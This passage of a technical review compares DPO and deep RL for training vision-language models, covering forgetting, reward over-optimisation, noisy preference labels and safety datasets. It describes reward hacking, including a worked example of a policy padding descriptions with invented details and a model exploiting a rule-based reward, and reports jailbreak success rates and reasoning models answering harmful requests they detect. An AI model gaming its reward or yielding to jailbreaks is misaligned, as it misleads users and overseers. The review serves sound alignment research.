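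UI-TARS-2 relies on multi-turn RL, in which the agent acts over many steps in an environment and learns from the results. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes software for running these multi-step attempts at scale. Beyond ordinary screen tasks, it reports scores of 29.6 on BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, and 68.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairing software. The developers take these scores as a sign that their training method transfers to other interactive tasks.

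The change resembles the Qwen team's move from DPO to deep RL, and its effect is equally hard to isolate because UI-TARS-2 also has new environments, a new process for collecting data and a way of merging specialised agents. The two reports do show why a developer might want both methods, since corrections are useful for mistakes that are visible on the screen where they happen, and multi-turn RL is useful for those that become visible only later.

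### Keeping old skills

A model that learns new tasks one after another can lose the ability to do earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of image questions in sequence. They measured forgetting as

$$F=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\big(P_i^{\text{final}}-P_i^{\text{best}}\big),$$

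where $P_i$ is the accuracy on task $i$. For example, SFT's accuracy on science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, which contributes $-19.1$ to the sum.

The table shows average accuracy on the seven tasks, forgetting, and scores on three general tests. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in text. ReMax is an RL algorithm that compares a sampled answer with the model's most likely one.

| Training | Seven tasks | Forgetting | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
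|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT | 54.0 | −10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

GRPO forgot much less than SFT and slightly improved all three general scores, but another RL algorithm, ReMax, lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro. The SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and larger updates alone could cause more forgetting. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%, so in some cases GRPO retained more but learned less of the new task.

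Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed the average accuracy on the seven tasks, but it made training unstable, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints. The POPE score with reasoning prompts also fell to 74.2, so the penalty seems to protect against hallucination.

Lai and colleagues instead suggest that GRPO forgets less because it updates selectively. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong, whereas SFT pushes it towards the reference answer, however far that is from its own answers. But when they removed the questions that the model could not answer at the start, keeping about half the data, forgetting got worse, from −2.3 to −4.5. This doesn't fit their explanation well, because removing questions the model learned nothing from should have made little difference. Some of those questions probably became answerable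 during training.

Deep RL can reduce forgetting, but it doesn't prevent it. *Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting rises sharply across several RL algorithms when successive tasks differ greatly. The paper's own method, which limits risky updates and chooses training examples more carefully, reduced final forgetting by 79.8% compared with RLOO.

Lai and colleagues tested only SFT and three RL algorithms, so we can't tell from either result how DPO compares. We might expect some forms of DPO to do well. DPO uses a reference model, and iterative DPO with right-or-wrong labels, like GRPO, learns nothing when all the answers to a question are wrong. DPO on recorded answers lacks this second safeguard, because a stronger model may have written the preferred answer. In Song and colleagues' experiments, DPO preserved scores that SFT lowered, but DPO had a smaller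 learning rate there too, and the model didn't learn a sequence of tasks.

### Testing all three kinds of adaptation together

A single experiment could cover much of what is missing. Researchers would take one robot model after SFT and train copies of it with PPO, GRPO, DPO on recorded trajectories, and iterative DPO. They would run each method twice, once with only a success signal and once with detailed scores like GRAPE's. Both trajectories in each preference pair would start from the same state, and every method would get the same number of simulated steps and similar tuning effort.

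If iterative DPO with detailed scores matched PPO, sparse rewards and old data would explain most of DPO's poor result in Liu and colleagues' study. If PPO still outperformed both DPO and GRPO with the same scores and fresh trajectories, the likely reason would be its value model, which the other two lack. An SFT run on demonstrations that include recoveries would show how much of PPO's advantage comes from practising corrections.

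The researchers would then test each model on unfamiliar objects, positions and images, reporting both its success rate and how far that rate fell from training conditions. Next they would train every model on a second, very different task until all performed it equally well, then retest them on the first task. Otherwise, a method could appear to forget less only because it had learned less. The final tests should use a physical robot and far more than ten trials per task, because success rates of 70% and 90% are hard to distinguish with only ten.

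## Errors in the feedback and their effect on safety

A simulator can check whether a carrot is on a plate, but it is much harder to check whether a long description is accurate or an answer is safe. To judge these, developers rely on people, other models, or a reward model trained on recorded choices, and all three make mistakes. DPO and deep RL can both pass those mistakes on to the model being trained, but in different ways.

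### How a policy exploits its reward

Suppose a user values each correct detail in a description at 1 point and each invented one at −2. A reward model uses the same scale but detects only a quarter of the invented details and counts the rest as correct. An invented detail then scores $0.25\times(-2)+0.75\times 1=0.25$ points on average.

| Description of the parked motorcycle | Correct details | Invented details | Value to the user | Average reward |
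|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Long and confident | 6 | 4 | −2 | 7 |

PPO or GRPO would make the long description more likely. Each additional invented detail raises the average reward, so the policy has no incentive to stop adding them. This behaviour is called reward hacking. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges for text. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised a policy against that one, and tracked the gold score. For RL, the gold score followed

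$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back where it started once $d$ is $e$ times as large, which is a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak.

A KL penalty can keep the policy from over-optimising a flawed reward, but it doesn't correct the reward, and a developer rarely knows when further optimisation will start to make the model worse. Other defences improve the reward itself. Sun and colleagues gave their reward model facts about the image. Rule-based rewards leave less room for error, although the VLM-R1 model still exploited one of them. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) proposes combining several reward signals so that training depends less on any one learned model,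 and notes that very few good multimodal reward models are public.

### DPO can be over-trained too

DPO fits its implicit reward to the same imperfect labels, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fitting to these labels causes similar problems. They trained text models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

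As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, much as in deep RL. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

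Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward at ranking pairs predicted the quality of a model's summaries, so a developer who watches only the loss could train well past the best point. Length was one feature that the models, especially the smaller ones, exploited, but correcting for it did not remove the decline in quality.

Wrong or conflicting labels leave DPO with many solutions that have the same loss. Suppose one annotator prefers "no one is riding it" to "the motorcycle is parked", and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when both answers have the same log-ratio between policy and reference probabilities. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.49, a policy that keeps those probabilities has the same loss as one that cuts both to 0.01 and gives the remaining 0.98 to answers nobody compared, which could include "the rider is a woman".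 In a small artificial task with only one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Deep RL and DPO fail differently. Deep RL searches for answers that score well, so it readily finds faults in the reward model. DPO can't search, but it can shift the model towards answers that no label covers. The 2024 study shows that DPO is vulnerable, but it did not train PPO for comparison, so whether DPO is more or less vulnerable than deep RL remains unknown from its results.

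### Over-fitting to easy pairs

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran a later test on images in *DA-DPO*. They argue that DPO learns too much from pairs in which the better answer is obvious. They held out a tenth of a dataset of 180,000 pairs, sorted it into four groups by estimated difficulty, and tracked the implicit reward during training. The reward stayed higher for the easiest group than for the hardest throughout.

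Their remedy estimates how easy each pair is from how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the rejected one does, according to CLIP, and how much more probable it is under LLaVA. They combine these two measures into a number between 0 and 1, add 1, and multiply $\beta$ by the result, so the easiest pairs get nearly twice the usual $\beta$.

The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination and accuracy on two general tests, GQA and SEED-Bench.

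| Model | Training | Hallucination | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 36.4% | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 35.7% | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DA-DPO | 28.0% | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | None | 33.9% | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | DPO | 45.7% | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | DA-DPO | 32.2% | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | None | 70.4% | 59.6 | 75.8 |
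| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | DPO | 59.0% | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | DA-DPO | 51.8% | 59.2 | 75.6 |

DPO lowered both general scores on every model, and DA-DPO recovered some or most of the loss. The 17-point fall on GQA was unusually large and came from a DPO model that another group had released. With the other two models, the GQA score fell by 2 to 5 points. When Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, it fell by 2.2 points after training on VLFeedback and by 1.3 after training on LLaVA-RLHF's human choices.

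Discarding the easy pairs worked less well. Removing half the data this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GQA score from 45.3 to 56.3, but its SEED-Bench score fell further, from 57.7 to 52.2. The hardest pairs were not always the most useful. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of them are mislabelled, with a "rejected" answer that is correct. This makes choosing data difficult, because the pairs that teach fine distinctions are also the ones that annotators and models most often get wrong.

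### More careful human feedback

*MM-RLHF* improves the labels themselves, which is more expensive. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers to about 30,000 questions and explained their decisions, producing over 120,000 comparisons. An annotator wrote a correct answer if all the answers to a question were equally bad, and deliberately added an error to one if all were equally good. Questions with long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

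The researchers used these explanations to train a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. On 170 held-out pairs from the same dataset, the model chose the better answer 75% of the time without critiques, 79% when trained on the annotators' short notes, and 85% when trained on versions of those notes expanded by GPT-4o. With a human critique, it reached 93%. Most of its remaining mistakes therefore seem to come from judging the answer rather than from converting that judgement into a score.

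They then trained with DPO, using the reward model's margin $\delta$ between the two answers to adjust $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\big(1+w(1-e^{-k\delta})\big),$$

where $\beta_0=0.1$, and $w$ and $k$ set the size and speed of the adjustment. Like DA-DPO, this raises $\beta$ when the better answer is clear. But the *MM-RLHF* team describe it as giving clear pairs *more* influence, while Qiu and colleagues describe it as holding them back.

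Clear preference pairs, which have a larger $\beta$, affect the gradient more early in training, but their effect fades sooner. A pair's weight in the gradient is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. At the start $\Delta=0$, and doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the weight from 0.05 to 0.10. The weights are equal when $\Delta$ reaches about 8.8. At $\Delta=20$, the weight is 0.004 for the pair with the larger $\beta$ and 0.012 for the other.

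On the project's own safety tests, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The paper's statement that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half holds only for this model, since the rates for two smaller models fell from 46.6% to 38.9% and from 65.4% to 47.1%. The 7B model also got worse at recognising dangerous items (from 82% to 76%) and became slightly more vulnerable to images altered to make it describe something else. The vision encoder stayed frozen, which may have limited how much training could improve either result.

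### How accurate multimodal reward models are

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, compared reward models on three benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of two answers, where random guessing would be right half the time. For each question, their own model, VL-MDR, picks the three most relevant of 21 criteria, such as counting or harmful content, and combines its scores on those.

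| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety part of Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 82.4 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 73.0 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.2 | 66.6 | 89.9 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 82.3 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 85.3 |

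Even the best judges were wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs in the two broader benchmarks. The commercial models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

A high average score is also weak evidence that a reward model judges safety well. VL-MDR had the highest score on VL-RewardBench but was close to chance on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, where the model from *MM-RLHF* scored 92.9%. On the safety pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, VL-MDR did better, scoring 81.3% against 68.8% for the *MM-RLHF* model. Developers who want to use a reward model for safety therefore have to test it on the kind of request that matters to them. Scores also depend on the test set-up. *MM-RLHF* reports 74% for GPT-4o on its own benchmark, while Chen and colleagues measured 58% on the same benchmark.

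DPO seems to tolerate a good deal of error in its preference labels, at least when the pairs are easier to judge than those in VL-RewardBench. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to label preference pairs, then trained LLaVA-OneVision 7B on each set with DPO. Its score on WildVision, which measures open-ended conversation, rose from 54.9 to 68.3 with VL-MDR's labels and to 67.1 with those of MM-RLHF-Reward, even though the two reward models are 23 points apart on VL-RewardBench. Nobody ran PPO or GRPO with the same reward models. Those methods might tolerate less error, since they can find responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly.

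### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison on safety. Its dataset has 100,788 examples covering 53 kinds of harm. Twelve models supplied the answers, and GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair, considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, swapping the order, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO and with PPO on increasing amounts of the data.

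The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on MM-SafetyBench for images and on AdvBench for text. The harm score compares answers with the original model's; 50 means no improvement, and lower is safer. The helpfulness column shows the win rate against GPT-4V on questions that both models answered safely.

| Training pairs | Method | Image attacks | Text attacks | Harm score | Helpfulness |
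|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% | 99.8% | – | – |
| 5,000 | DPO | 4.5% | 40.0% | 15.3 | 42.9% |
| 5,000 | PPO | 10.3% | 85.8% | 17.2 | 48.5% |
| 10,000 | DPO | 2.5% | 6.5% | 13.8 | 40.9% |
| 10,000 | PPO | 4.3% | 17.5% | 9.3 | 67.6% |
| 30,000 | DPO | 0.6% | 0.0% | 13.6 | 45.7% |
| 30,000 | PPO | 0.7% | 3.3% | 10.9 | 52.1% |
| 90,000 | DPO | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.4 | 50.6% |
| 90,000 | PPO | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8.8 | 71.0% |

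DPO made the model safe with less data than PPO needed. With the full dataset, both methods stopped nearly every attack, and PPO's answers were more helpful. PPO also damaged other skills slightly less. After training on 90,000 pairs, the POPE score had fallen from 85.9 to 82.1 with PPO and to 80.3 with DPO.

PPO's lead in helpfulness is uncertain. Its score fell from 67.6% to 52.1% and then rose to 71.0% as the data grew, so single runs evidently vary a lot. On a separate test of text-only helpfulness, both methods ended at exactly 70. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings to test the dataset rather than to optimise either algorithm. They suggest that an explicit reward helps balance two aims, but they did not test this.

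Safety also depended on which models supplied the answers. After DPO training on about 10,000 pairs of answers drawn only from the three safest models, 65.4% of text attacks with an added prompt still succeeded, compared with 6.5% when the pairs came from all twelve models. Razin and colleagues found a similar failure in a text model, which refused less after training on pairs of two refusals, and traced it to likelihood displacement.

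### Separating safety from helpfulness

In SPA-VL, one label has to cover both aims, which hides a conflict between them. A flat refusal is safe but useless, and a detailed reply to a dangerous request is the opposite. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They trained a reward model $R$ on the first and a cost model $C$ on the second, where a positive cost means that an answer is unsafe. The policy maximises the average reward $J_R$ while keeping the average cost $J_C$ below a threshold $b$, which they do by solving

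$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad \lambda\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\lambda-\alpha(b-J_C),\,0,\,\nu_{\max}\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against a reply, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Suppose a harmful reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, their combined scores $R-\lambda C$ are 1.5 and 0.7, so the policy learns to comply. With $\lambda=3$, they are −1 and 3.2, so it learns to refuse. During training, $\lambda$ rises while replies are too harmful on average and falls once they are safe enough, which gives helpfulness more weight.

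Ji and colleagues found that training could collapse if $\lambda$ grew without limit, so they capped it at $\nu_{\max}$. Fixed values of $\lambda$ worked poorly unless chosen carefully, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. When $\lambda$ could change during training, helpfulness and safety both settled at win rates of around 70%, whatever its starting value.

Because the multiplier responds to the average cost, the model can meet the safety threshold even if a small share of its answers are dangerous. For example, if 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a threshold of 0.

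GPT-4o compared each trained model with the model it started from, so a 50% win rate means no change. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on the project's own test set, Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of comparisons on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. Training on the safety labels alone gave higher safety win rates, 79.3% with DPO and 95.7% with PPO. With LLaVA-1.6, DPO scored higher than PPO, 75.8% to 59.4%, so neither algorithm was reliably safer. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone made LLaVA-1.5 less safe, with a safety win rate of 23.5%.

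The constraint therefore improves balance but reduces safety somewhat. Ji and colleagues credit the better balance to explicit modelling of safety. But every DPO baseline learned from only one kind of label, and a version trained on both kinds might also have achieved a better balance.

Their cost model also needed a lot of data to judge safety accurately. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model was 82.2% accurate and the cost model only 54.5%. With 30,000 pairs, they reached 86.3% and 80.4%. Having too little data could help explain why PPO lagged behind DPO on 5,000 pairs in SPA-VL, since the reward model may have guided the policy poorly.

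Whether the danger lies in the image or the text also matters. Ji and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 21.3% of SPA-VL's requests without the images and 40.1% with them. A model trained on SPA-VL could therefore learn much of what it learns from the wording alone, and still fail to recognise the danger when a harmless-sounding question refers to a dangerous picture.

### Reasoning training and refusals

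After alignment, developers now often train models with RL on mathematics and other checkable problems, and several studies suggest that this can undo earlier safety training. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compared multimodal reasoning models with the models they were built from. Even when the researchers judged only the final answers, the attack success rate was 25.89% higher for the reasoning models. For those built on Qwen2.5, the increase was 40.06%. However, one model became safer.

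*Think in Safety* (2025) also found that reasoning models were easier to jailbreak, which means getting round a model's safeguards. Safety declined less on tests of recognising risks, and some models improved on these tests after reasoning for longer. This fits the findings of *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which examined the internal states of reasoning models. Midway through their reasoning, the signal associated with refusing was about as strong as in well-aligned models, but it dropped sharply in the final steps. These models apparently still detect harmful requests but answer them anyway.

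Both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL can weaken a model's safeguards. *SafeMLRM* groups the two together, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) cites work in which supervised training on reasoning and RL both weakened safeguards, along with evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can do the same. A likely common cause is that the training data never rewards a refusal. If a rule gives 1 point for the right answer to a geometry problem, declining to answer always earns 0. A KL penalty would offer some protection, but some recipes, including InternVL3.5's, omit it.

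The damage may be fairly easy to repair. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* reports that steering a model during the first steps of its reasoning restored safety without making the reasoning worse. Developers could also mix harmful requests into the RL stage and reward refusals. They would need to include harmless requests that sound alarming, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

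### Testing the methods with known errors

Researchers could find out which method is more affected by bad feedback by deliberately adding errors to the labels. They would take one vision-language model after SFT and a set of carefully checked preference pairs, then make two altered copies of the labels. In one, they would reverse 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. In the other, they would reverse labels only where this favours the longer answer, to imitate a judge biased towards length.

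The researchers would use each set of labels to train a DPO model directly and to train a reward model for PPO, GRPO and iterative DPO. People who can see the images would rate answers from many checkpoints, so that the researchers could compare quality at the same KL divergence. If deep RL deteriorates faster than DPO only under the biased labels, the likely reason is that it searches for high scores. If iterative DPO deteriorates just as fast, the cause is repeated use of a faulty reward model, not the RL objective.

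To test safety, researchers should give DPO the same separate labels for harm and helpfulness that Safe RLHF-V uses. They should then put every model through the same reasoning training, once with SFT and once with RL, each with and without harmful requests in the data. Before and after every stage, they should measure unsafe answers and needless refusals, both on requests where the danger is visible only in the image and on those where the text reveals it.
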